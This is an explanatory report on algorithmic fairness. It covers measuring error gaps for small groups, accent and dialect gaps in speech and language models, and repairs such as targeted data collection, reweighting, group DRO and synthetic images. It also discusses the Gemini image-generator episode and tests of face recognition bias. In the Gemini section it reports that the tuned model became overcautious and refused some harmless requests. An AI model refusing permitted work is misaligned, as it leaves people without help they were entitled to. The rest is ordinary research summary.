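Adding data can make a model worse. In the collection of skin images, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. Rolf and colleagues tested the model on images from the other studies. It ranked a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen harmless lesion 90.5% of the time when trained without the large study's images and 89.0% of the time when trained with them.

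### Small groups, missing labels and overlapping groups

Disaggregated evaluation is least precise for the groups developers most need to check. If the assistant mishandles 10 of 50 test calls from people who stammer, the error rate is 20%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 33%. With 100 errors in 500 calls, the interval narrows to about 17% to 24%. If only 5% of callers stammer, the clinics would need about 10,000 random calls to get 500 from people who stammer, so recruiting volunteers would be much cheaper.

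Some common methods fail on very small samples. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the cases already collected. If ten calls contain no errors, every new sample also has none, and the method gives a range of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval for the same calls runs up to about 28%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes this weakness in bootstrapping. For groups with few cases, it proposes a Bayesian method that updates a range of plausible error rates as cases arrive.

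Overlapping groups make the shortage worse. Two sexes, five age bands, six accents and the presence or absence of a stammer create 120 combinations. A test set of 6,000 calls would contain an average of 50 per combination, and some would have none. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, gives an interval with every result and lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine. A minimum size is sensible, but developers should mark the excluded groups as untested, or readers may assume they had no problems.

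Often nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. A developer can still measure a gap by asking volunteers to describe themselves for a test set, without labeling all the training data. Using a program to guess each person's group can understate the gap. If half of the callers it classes as stammering are in fact fluent, a 20% error rate for callers who stammer will look like 11%, because it is averaged with the fluent callers' 2%.

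The way test cases are selected can also hide unequal errors. If the clinics tested only on calls that ended with a booking, they would leave out most of the calls that the assistant cut off, and both groups might seem to get equally good service. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, warns that such selection can invalidate the comparison. It recommends stating how the cases were selected and which assumptions about cause and effect the comparison relies on.

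### Recent speech and language models

Speech recognizers have not consistently become fairer across accents, although many people expected them to as developers trained bigger models on more recordings. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. It measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In each set, it compared a standard accent, usually mainstream US English, with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

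New systems could also be much worse than older ones. Meta designed its MMS system to cover more than 1,000 languages. On one set of English recordings by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, its error rate was 65 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Developers may not have noticed such losses, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered accents at all.

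These figures probably exaggerate the typical gap, because Metzger and colleagues chose the worst accent in each set. Their test included only 16 systems, so it could also miss a moderate improvement over time. But the results contradict the idea that larger models will reliably solve the problem without targeted work.

The study measured errors without varying the training data, so it cannot prove what caused the errors. Other evidence suggests that the data contributed. Whisper was trained on more than 680,000 hours of audio, mostly from widely spoken varieties of a few languages. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) found that it recognized Midwestern American speech as English every time, but Malaysian-accented English only 61.4% of the time.

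The strongest evidence comes from adding the missing speech to the training data. *TRIDENT* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers collected 42.58 hours of Jamaican Patois. A large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89% on Patois, while a smaller version fine-tuned on the collected speech had a rate of 30%. The researchers' fitted formula suggests that doubling the amount of data reduces errors by 17%, and doubling the model's size by 16%. TRIDENT's designers took this as a reason to favor data over size, although the difference is slight.

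Text models have similar gaps. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on one test and 7 to 20 on another. Part of that drop comes from the method, because rewording questions that were all answered correctly can only lower the score. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, struggled to identify which variety of English a user was writing.

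*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using matched reasoning questions without first selecting the ones that models got right. Nine small open models scored an average of 3.09 points lower when the questions were in African American English. Random typing errors and translations into other languages lowered their scores by at most 1.23 points. Larger models, including GPT-5.5, also did worse on African American English.

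One suspected cause of the gap was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model, because it breaks African American English into more pieces. Yang instead fed the models the questions one character at a time. The gap grew in five of the nine models and shrank in four, so the way the tokenizer splits a question cannot explain much of it. Before their final training stages, the models also predicted African American English less well, which is what one would expect if their training data had contained less of it. But Yang trained no models, so could not show which stage of training created the gap.

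Someone would have to retrain a model on a different mix of data to settle the question, and outsiders rarely know the original mix. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclosed. The average score was 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than the year before, and most companies revealed little about their training data. The clinics would need the developer's help to find out whether the speech recognizer's training data included enough stammered speech.

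## Which repairs for unrepresentative data work, and what do they cost?

Collecting more data from the people a system fails is usually the best repair for unrepresentative training data, because it gives the model new information about them. But it can be slow and expensive, so developers often start by making better use of the data they have. The repairs below are for developers who have already ruled out other causes, such as a timer or a wrong label.

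| Repair | What the developer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection | Gathers and labels new examples from the group | Money, time and participants' privacy |
| Reweighting | Makes the group's examples count for more in training | Less stable results |
| Resampling | Repeats the group's examples or drops other people's | Memorized examples or lost data |
| Training for the worst-off group | Minimizes the highest group error instead of the average | Some average accuracy |
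| Retraining the last layer | Relearns only the final decision step, on balanced data | A balanced set of labeled examples |
| Synthetic data | Adds artificial examples | Computing time and the generator's own mistakes |
| Group-specific thresholds | Uses a different cutoff for each group | More errors of the opposite kind, and legal risk |
| Limiting use | Sends some cases to a person | Staff time and slower service |

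### Collecting the missing examples

Researchers have tested these repairs mainly on medical images, which often come with a diagnosis and the patient's age and sex. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis. They matched patients with dark skin to patients with light skin by diagnosis, age, sex and date. They tested models that distinguish cancers from harmless lesions, then fine-tuned two of them on the new photographs.

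The table gives results from the study's preprint as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen harmless lesion, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Before the repair, DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. It caught 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin. Fine-tuning on the new photographs closed the gap and improved results for both groups. Daneshjou and colleagues had also tried training methods designed to make DeepDerm more robust without the new photographs, but the gap did not shrink, which suggests that the model needed different data.

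The collection included only 48 cancers on dark skin, and all the photographs came from one hospital system. But *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reproduced both the gap between skin tones and its narrowing after fine-tuning. It also found that models did worse when a lesion was close in color to the surrounding skin. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, put the average gap at 0.07 AUC.

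*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that skin tone is only part of the problem. One model it tested had been trained on pictures of cancers and other growths, mostly on light skin. The model's balanced accuracy, which gives every disease category equal weight, was 0.62 on familiar conditions but 0.21 on a varied set that included eczema and infections, close to the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven categories. When diagnoses were similar, the gap between skin tones was 0.14 for this model and 0.10 to 0.18 across all four models tested, and it did not always favor light skin.

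This doesn't overturn the 2022 result, because Kunwor and colleagues had only 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group, and the gap between the best and worst of three groups that small will be above zero by chance alone. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, also found that a skin model's errors depended on the condition, not demographics, but their descriptive data list only 63 patients in the two darkest skin categories. A developer who collects more pictures of dark skin should make sure the pictures include the diseases that patients with dark skin have, or the new model may still fail those patients.

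The amount of new data needed depends heavily on the starting model. In the study by Kunwor and colleagues, a model already trained on a wide range of skin diseases scored 0.41 with ten labeled examples per category, about as well as it did with the full training set. The cancer model scored only 0.19 with ten examples per category.

Targeted collection also works for speech, as the Jamaican Patois recordings showed with Whisper. For the clinics' assistant, that would mean collecting phone recordings from many people with different kinds of stammer.

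### What consent and fair pay cost

Developers have often avoided the cost of collection by copying pictures from the web without asking the people in them. Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to show that images can be collected with consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants signed consent forms explaining how others would use their images and personal data. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. The median pay for people in the pictures was 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

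To build FHIBE, a dataset designed for evaluation, Sony AI bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent roughly $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each image it kept, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. A second project could reuse some of this work, but a million images at the same purchase price would still cost $10.75 million. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to collect images this way at the scale needed for training. FHIBE can help a developer find a gap, but it does not supply the training data to close it.

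Good pay also attracted fraud, because recruiting companies offered more for hard-to-find groups, which gave people a reason to submit strangers' photographs. Sony AI removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then searched online for a random sample of 400 remaining participants and found pictures of 14, so perhaps 3.5% of those remaining were also suspect. The removals also changed the mix of people in the dataset, because the suspicious images more often showed older people and people with lighter skin.

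A deeper objection is that collecting more data about a marginalized group exposes its members to more surveillance, even if they consent and receive fair pay. A developer can sometimes avoid this by finding a more specific cause of the model's errors. Tests with FHIBE showed that three face-verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her". Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variation in hairstyles. A developer could therefore train the model to match faces despite changes in hairstyle, instead of collecting many more women's faces. When more data is necessary, the people who provide it should at least benefit from the repaired system.

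### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting uses the existing data but makes some examples count for more. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a system's users but only 500 of its 10,000 training cases, or 5%. Each case gets a weight equal to its group's share of users divided by its share of the training data:

weight for the group = 0.20/0.05 = 4

weight for everyone else = 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84

During training, the developer multiplies the error on each case by its weight. The 500 cases then count as 2,000, and the other 9,500 count as 8,000.

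The drawback is that a few cases now have a large influence, so the results depend more on which people happened to be in the sample. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)²/sum of squared weights = 10,000²/(500 × 4² + 9,500 × 0.842²) ≈ 6,800

The weighted data give about as precise an estimate of the overall average as 6,800 equally weighted cases would. The developer still has only 500 examples from the group, because weighting adds no new information.

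Reweighting can still help when the training data includes the relevant cases but gives them too little weight. One assistant had to use a single waiting time for all callers, and training selected the short one when people who stammer made 5% of the training calls. If those calls had 20% of the weight, the average error would be 5.6% with the short wait and 3.4% with the long one, so training would select the long wait. But reweighting would not help a speech recognizer whose training data contained no examples of certain kinds of stammer.

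Resampling has a similar effect. To raise the group's share to 20% by oversampling, the developer would repeat each of its 500 cases almost five times, and a flexible model may then memorize them. Undersampling to the same share would mean discarding 7,500 of the other 9,500 cases. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) reports a skin-disease experiment in which oversampling slightly narrowed the gap between men and women and improved overall performance. Oversampling takes very little work to try, so it is a sensible baseline for judging more elaborate repairs.

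### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is a numerical penalty for errors. Group DRO instead looks for the model θ that achieves

min over θ of [max over g of L_g(θ)]

where L_g(θ) is the average loss for group g. During training, the program increases the weight of groups with a high loss and reduces the weight of the others. In the example of the two waiting times, the worst group's error is 20% with the short wait and 5% with the long one. Group DRO would choose the long wait however rare stammering was in the data.

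*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gave the right answer. One model had to say whether celebrities in photographs were blond. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, so it could do well by relying on gender. Another had to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, which were usually shown against water and land respectively. A language model had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another, and words such as "never" often signalled a contradiction.

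| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair color | 94.8% | 91.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Birds | 97.3% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Sentences | 82.5% | 81.4% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

These are large gains for the worst-off groups, while average accuracy fell by one to four points. However, the group DRO results depend on stopping training early. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the hair-color model until it fitted nearly all its examples, accuracy for the worst group under group DRO was 41.1%. By then the model had almost no loss on any group's training data, so there was no worst group left to concentrate on. Reweighting can fail for the same reason, because giving a group's errors more weight has no effect when those errors are zero.

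A model's accuracy usually drops more between training and testing for small groups than for large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. The addition is ten times larger for a group with 100 examples than for one with 10,000, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

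Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which many developers don't have. Also, if a group's recordings are too noisy for any model to interpret, that group's loss will stay high, and training will keep prioritizing it to the detriment of the other groups.

### Retraining only the last step

A model that does badly on a group may already have learned what it needs to classify that group correctly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a similar bird model on pictures in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The model had learned to recognize the birds, but its final layer, which turns its internal numbers into an answer, gave the background too much weight.

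Kirichenko and colleagues' repair freezes all but the model's last layer, then retrains that layer on a small set of new examples in which the misleading clue no longer predicts the right answer. For large image models, this took minutes on a single graphics processor. On standard tests, it could match or beat methods that need far more computation.

Rikhye and colleagues had similar success with Google's skin model, which originally listed the right diagnosis among its top three for 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. Retraining the last layer with extra examples of rarer conditions raised these figures to 86% and 84%, and retraining the whole model raised them to 85% and 83%. Adjusting the model's scores to match how common each condition was at the new clinics also recovered some of the lost accuracy, without new training images.

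Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on realistic medical data, retraining the last layer could help the worst group but left the model vulnerable to misleading clues. It also can't supply knowledge the model never acquired, which is why the cancer model tested by Kunwor and colleagues stayed near 0.2 however much data its new last layer received. Still, retraining the last layer takes little enough computing to try before a full retraining. If it fails on balanced data, the problem probably lies deeper in the model.

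### Artificial examples

A developer can also train a generator on real images and use it to make more images of the missing group. For example, the developer might request a chest X-ray of a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia. Most recent studies use diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image.

Ktena and colleagues produced the best-known early results. In their hardest skin test, the training data contained at most 100 images from the underrepresented sex. Adding synthetic images raised the share of high-risk conditions the model detected by 27.3% on images like those in its training data and 63.5% on images from Australia, relative to the original model. On the Australian images, the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. But the generator's training data included unlabeled images from the same Australian source, so this was not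 a test on an entirely new setting. A developer could do the same only with access to images from the place where the system will be used.

Later studies found a better way to use synthetic images. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, generated 565,154 chest X-rays. Mixing them with about 66,000 real ones raised average AUC by 2.7%. Training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterward raised it by 6.5%, probably because training on real images last can correct the generator's mistakes. Training in this order also reduced the gap in underdiagnosis (declaring a sick patient healthy) by an average of 19.3%, but large gaps remained. Among patients grouped by sex and age at the home hospital in Boston, the gap fell from 61 percentage points to 52.

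Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs on lung scans for COVID-19 in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They divided patients into ten groups by sex and age and scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

| Training data | Average over the ten groups | Worst group |
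|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic images, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic images, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Undersampling slightly improved results for the worst-performing group but lowered the average. Training on balanced synthetic images first improved that group's results far more. Mixing the synthetic images with only 500 real ones made performance worse, because the generator's quirks influenced the model more than the real images did.

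The saving in the last row of the table is smaller than it looks, because the generator was trained on another 62,829 real images. The classifiers' test images also appear to come from that set, which could make the synthetic methods look better than they are. Still, other recent studies have also found benefits from synthetic images. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports a gap between racial groups of 0.014 AUC for a model trained on synthetic images, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real ones.

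Computing is fairly cheap. Moroianu and colleagues used up to 80 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train their generator and 360 to produce the images, which would come to about $900 at an assumed $2 an hour. Getting enough data is harder. The generator was trained on only 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients, and its images of them more often failed an automated check that they showed the requested race. As a result, the final set had about 98,000 images of Asian patients and 156,000 of each other group. Generators may therefore work least well for the groups that most need extra images. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, warns that generated skin images can underrepresent dark skin or be unreliable for diagnosis.

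Synthetic images can still compromise privacy, because a generator can memorize and reproduce a real patient's picture. The risk is probably greatest for people with rare conditions, because few other patients resemble them. Ktena and colleagues list this problem as unsolved and say that synthetic data should complement the collection of real data, not replace it.

Synthetic images may also help developers test models on small groups. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) looked at rare combinations of sex, race and age with 6 to 47 real test images each. Synthetic test sets reduced the error in estimates of a model's accuracy by 69%. But a generator that depicts a group inaccurately will produce a misleading test, so developers should check the result against real patients.

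### Different cutoffs for different groups

Changing a model's cutoff requires no new training data. Suppose a skin model scores lesions from 0 to 100 and refers any that score above a cutoff for biopsy. Groups A and B each have 100 cancers and 900 harmless lesions.

| Cutoff | A: cancers found | A: harmless lesions referred | B: cancers found | B: harmless lesions referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
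| 50 for both | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| 50 for A, 35 for B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| 35 for both | 97 | 270 | 90 | 270 |

The lower cutoff for group B finds 20 more cancers but also leads to 180 unnecessary biopsies. That may well be worth it, though the model is no better at telling the two kinds of lesion apart, and group B's patients undergo extra biopsies because of that weakness.

Separate cutoffs can also be illegal. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cutoff scores on job-related tests according to race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Doctors, by contrast, routinely use different hemoglobin cutoffs for men and women when diagnosing anemia. But adjustments by race have caused harm in medicine. A formula for kidney function once made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same test result, which could delay a transplant.

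A developer can often avoid sorting people by group. One option is to use the lower cutoff for everybody, as in the last row, and accept the extra referrals. Another is to let people choose. For example, the clinics' assistant could offer every caller more time to speak. This would help callers who stammer, have a poor phone line or are looking for their diary, and nobody would have to disclose a disability.

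### Limiting where the system is used

Sometimes the safest repair is to stop using the system on people or cases it handles badly. The developer lists the groups and conditions it has tested, then adds a check that sends anything else to a person. This is particularly useful for conditions missing from the training data. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, describes a contest in which the best skin model's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data closer to everyday practice. It notes that a model may answer confidently when referring the patient to a doctor would be safer.

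Limiting a system's use adds work for staff and waiting time for the people they serve. If the clinics receive 10,000 calls a month, 5% of them from people who stammer, having a receptionist answer those calls at four minutes each takes about 33 extra hours of staff time a month. If those callers also have to wait 20 minutes while everyone else gets an instant answer, the clinics have replaced one inequality with another. A limit on use should therefore come with enough staff and a date for reviewing it.

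### Do the gains last at a new hospital?

A model that is fair where its developer tested it can be unfair elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. With ordinary training, the rate at which models missed an enlarged heart differed by as much as 20 percentage points between old and young patients. Group DRO and methods that remove demographic information from the model closed that gap with little loss of overall performance.

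The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other institutions in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the connection was weak.

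One model moved in the opposite direction, from California to Boston. At the original hospital, it was about equally likely to label sick men and sick women as healthy. At the new hospital, this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of 3.2 points that tests at the original hospital alone would not have revealed.

The 2025 results from Moroianu and colleagues are more encouraging, but they don't remove the problem. At outside hospitals, training first on synthetic images reduced the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups by 16% on average. At the Spanish hospital, however, the gap between groups defined by sex and age rose from 0.295 to 0.315. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the increase may be due to chance, but it is not an improvement. In Boston, the gap between groups defined by sex and race stayed at 0.149. *Assessing the generalizability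 of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that some models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the ability to recognize healthy patients as healthy, at outside sites.

When developers can't test at the new site in advance, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the model whose internal representations are least predictive of patients' demographics. On average, this led to smaller fairness gaps at other sites than choosing the model that looked fairest at the original site. The method only helps developers choose among models, and every hospital should still measure errors for its own patients before relying on one. That requires local cases with confirmed diagnoses, which a small clinic may struggle to collect.

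### Equality that helps nobody

A gap can shrink because results get worse for the better-served group, as with the clinics' timer. Researchers call this leveling down. A training method that rewards nothing except a small gap can cause it unintentionally. Yang and colleagues also encountered the conflict between equal error rates and accurate probabilities in their tests.

It is hard to see what a patient gains from someone else's misdiagnosis, although some philosophers and lawyers value equality for its own sake. Developers can guard against leveling down by requiring every repair to improve results for the worst-off group. Several of the better repairs pass this test. Fine-tuning on the Stanford photographs helped patients with both light and dark skin. Moroianu and colleagues improved results for seven of the eight groups defined by sex and race in Boston, with no significant change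 for Asian women. *FairGen* (2026), which also uses synthetic images, narrowed one gap mainly by raising AUC for male patients from 0.71 to 0.74.

Group DRO is a harder case because it lowers average accuracy, so the model becomes less accurate for people in larger groups. In the hair-color test, average accuracy fell three points while accuracy for the worst group rose 47, which seems a good trade. But a hospital should decide openly whether to accept such a trade, since three points could mean many missed diagnoses in a large group.

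### Google Photos and Gemini

Google's repair of its Photos app shows the limits of blocking a model's errors. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, discovered that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologized and stopped the app from using that label. This made sense as an emergency measure because it immediately prevented a deeply insulting mistake and inconvenienced users very little. But removing a label does not make a model better at recognizing Black people. When journalists tested the app in 2018 and again in 2023, it still could not find gorillas in users' photographs. The block also prevented outsiders from telling whether the underlying model had improved.

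Google's repair for its Gemini image generator overcorrected. Image generators often show mostly white people when a request doesn't mention race, partly because of the pictures they learned from, so Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It said the tuning had not accounted for requests where a range of people was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

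The aim was reasonable for a request such as "a doctor", which leaves the person's appearance open, but wrong for a request that specified a time and place. Google could have caught the mistake by testing open-ended requests for variety and specific ones for accuracy. Testing only open-ended requests would have made the repair look successful. Google began letting some paying users generate images of people again in August 2024, about six months later.

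## What happened when bias was found in face recognition?

Researchers and journalists have documented two responses to biased face recognition software in unusual detail. In the first, academics published error rates for three companies' products, and all three soon released more accurate versions. In the second, a laboratory found that face search software used by British police made more false matches for some groups than for others. Police leaders adopted a quick remedy, then abandoned it a month later because it produced fewer leads.

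### Gender Shades and the companies it named

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three programs that classified faces as male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, a Chinese product. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They measured errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

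Microsoft's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. IBM's misclassified 34.7% of the same women. The test included 271 darker-skinned women, so the 95% interval for IBM's error rate is about 29% to 41%, and chance cannot explain the gap between the two groups.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publishing and invited them to respond, much as a security researcher would under coordinated disclosure. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through newer versions of the companies' systems. They also tested systems from two more companies, Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

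| Company | Named in 2018? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three named companies improved most on the group the audit had highlighted, and their overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. In 2018, the two unnamed companies had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

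This makes it likely that the audit sped up the repairs, but the comparison cannot prove it. Nobody had run the portraits through Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so there is no way to tell how much either had improved by 2018. The comparison group was also only two companies, and the companies named in the audit were not chosen at random. IBM announced an improved version at about the time the study came out, so its engineers must have started work before the publicity, though perhaps not before the private notice. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so good results on formal portraits of politicians may not carry over to other photographs.

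Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier, so the comparison also cannot show which repair worked.

Amazon disputed the follow-up, arguing in part that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognizing them. That is a fair point, and evidence about recognition has to come from other tests, but the difference hardly excuses an error rate of 31% in guessing gender.

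### Government tests in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the main tests on algorithms that developers submit. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting NIST to assess differences between demographic groups in late 2019. NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million pictures. When deciding whether two pictures showed the same person, many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The gap varied greatly between algorithms, and a few showed very little difference.

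NIST still tests new versions as developers submit them, so its 2019 figures mostly describe software that developers have since replaced. Overall accuracy has improved a great deal, but false positive rates still differ widely between demographic groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the best-performing system as of March 2025. Among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50, that system had its lowest false positive rate, and the rate among women from West Africa who were older than 65 was 358 times higher.

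The ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't measure how often either group's faces produce an error. If the error rate for the men were one in a million, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800. That might be tolerable for unlocking a phone, where the software makes a single comparison, but is a much bigger problem when police compare one face with millions.

### How a police face search works

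The Police National Database (PND) lets forces across the United Kingdom share intelligence. It includes about 19 million custody photos, and police run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software.

An officer uploads a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. The software scores each stored picture for similarity to the probe and returns the highest-scoring ones as candidates. A trained operator compares the faces by eye. If the operator sees a match, an investigating officer reviews it and is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

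The match threshold is the lowest score at which the software will return a picture. A low threshold finds more of the people police are looking for, but it also returns more strangers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures the second problem with the false positive identification rate:

false positive identification rate = searches that return at least one candidate ÷ all searches, counting only searches for people who are not in the database

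If police search for 1,000 people who are not in the database and the software returns candidates for 27 of them, every candidate is the wrong person and the false positive rate is 2.7%.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm the PND used, version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. It used pictures of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search a set of about 180,000 real custody pictures with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The right person was in the set in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

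With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, so it was about equally good at finding people from every group. Its results differed between groups when the right person was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
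| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4%, so women account for nearly all of the difference between Black and white subjects. Among Asian subjects, men had a higher rate than women (5.3% compared with 3.0%), though that difference may be due to chance. The rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. Older people therefore had a lower false positive rate, although Biometric Update listed them among the groups with higher error rates.

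News reports often gave the result as a ratio of about 100 to 1 between Black and white women, or between Asian and white people. Those ratios are very imprecise because the rate for white subjects was so low that it may come from a single volunteer, and the 95% interval for Black women's rate runs from roughly 5% to 15%. The ratio also shrinks as the problem gets worse. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women's rate was only about five times white women's, but the gap had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57.

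The laboratory's percentages are not the error rates of real police searches. Its pictures were sharp and well framed, unlike much security footage. The police database is about a hundred times larger, so many more strangers could score highly. It also has a different mix of people, and NPL warns that this can change the gaps between groups.

A false match harms someone whose picture is in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe image. The two are usually of the same ethnicity and gender. NPL estimated the ethnicity and gender of the people falsely matched, assuming that the people police search for have the same mix as those they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates but about 1% of arrests, while white men made up 29% of the false candidates and 69% of arrests. The test set had equal numbers of each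 group, which exaggerates this contrast, since the real database presumably holds far more pictures of white men.

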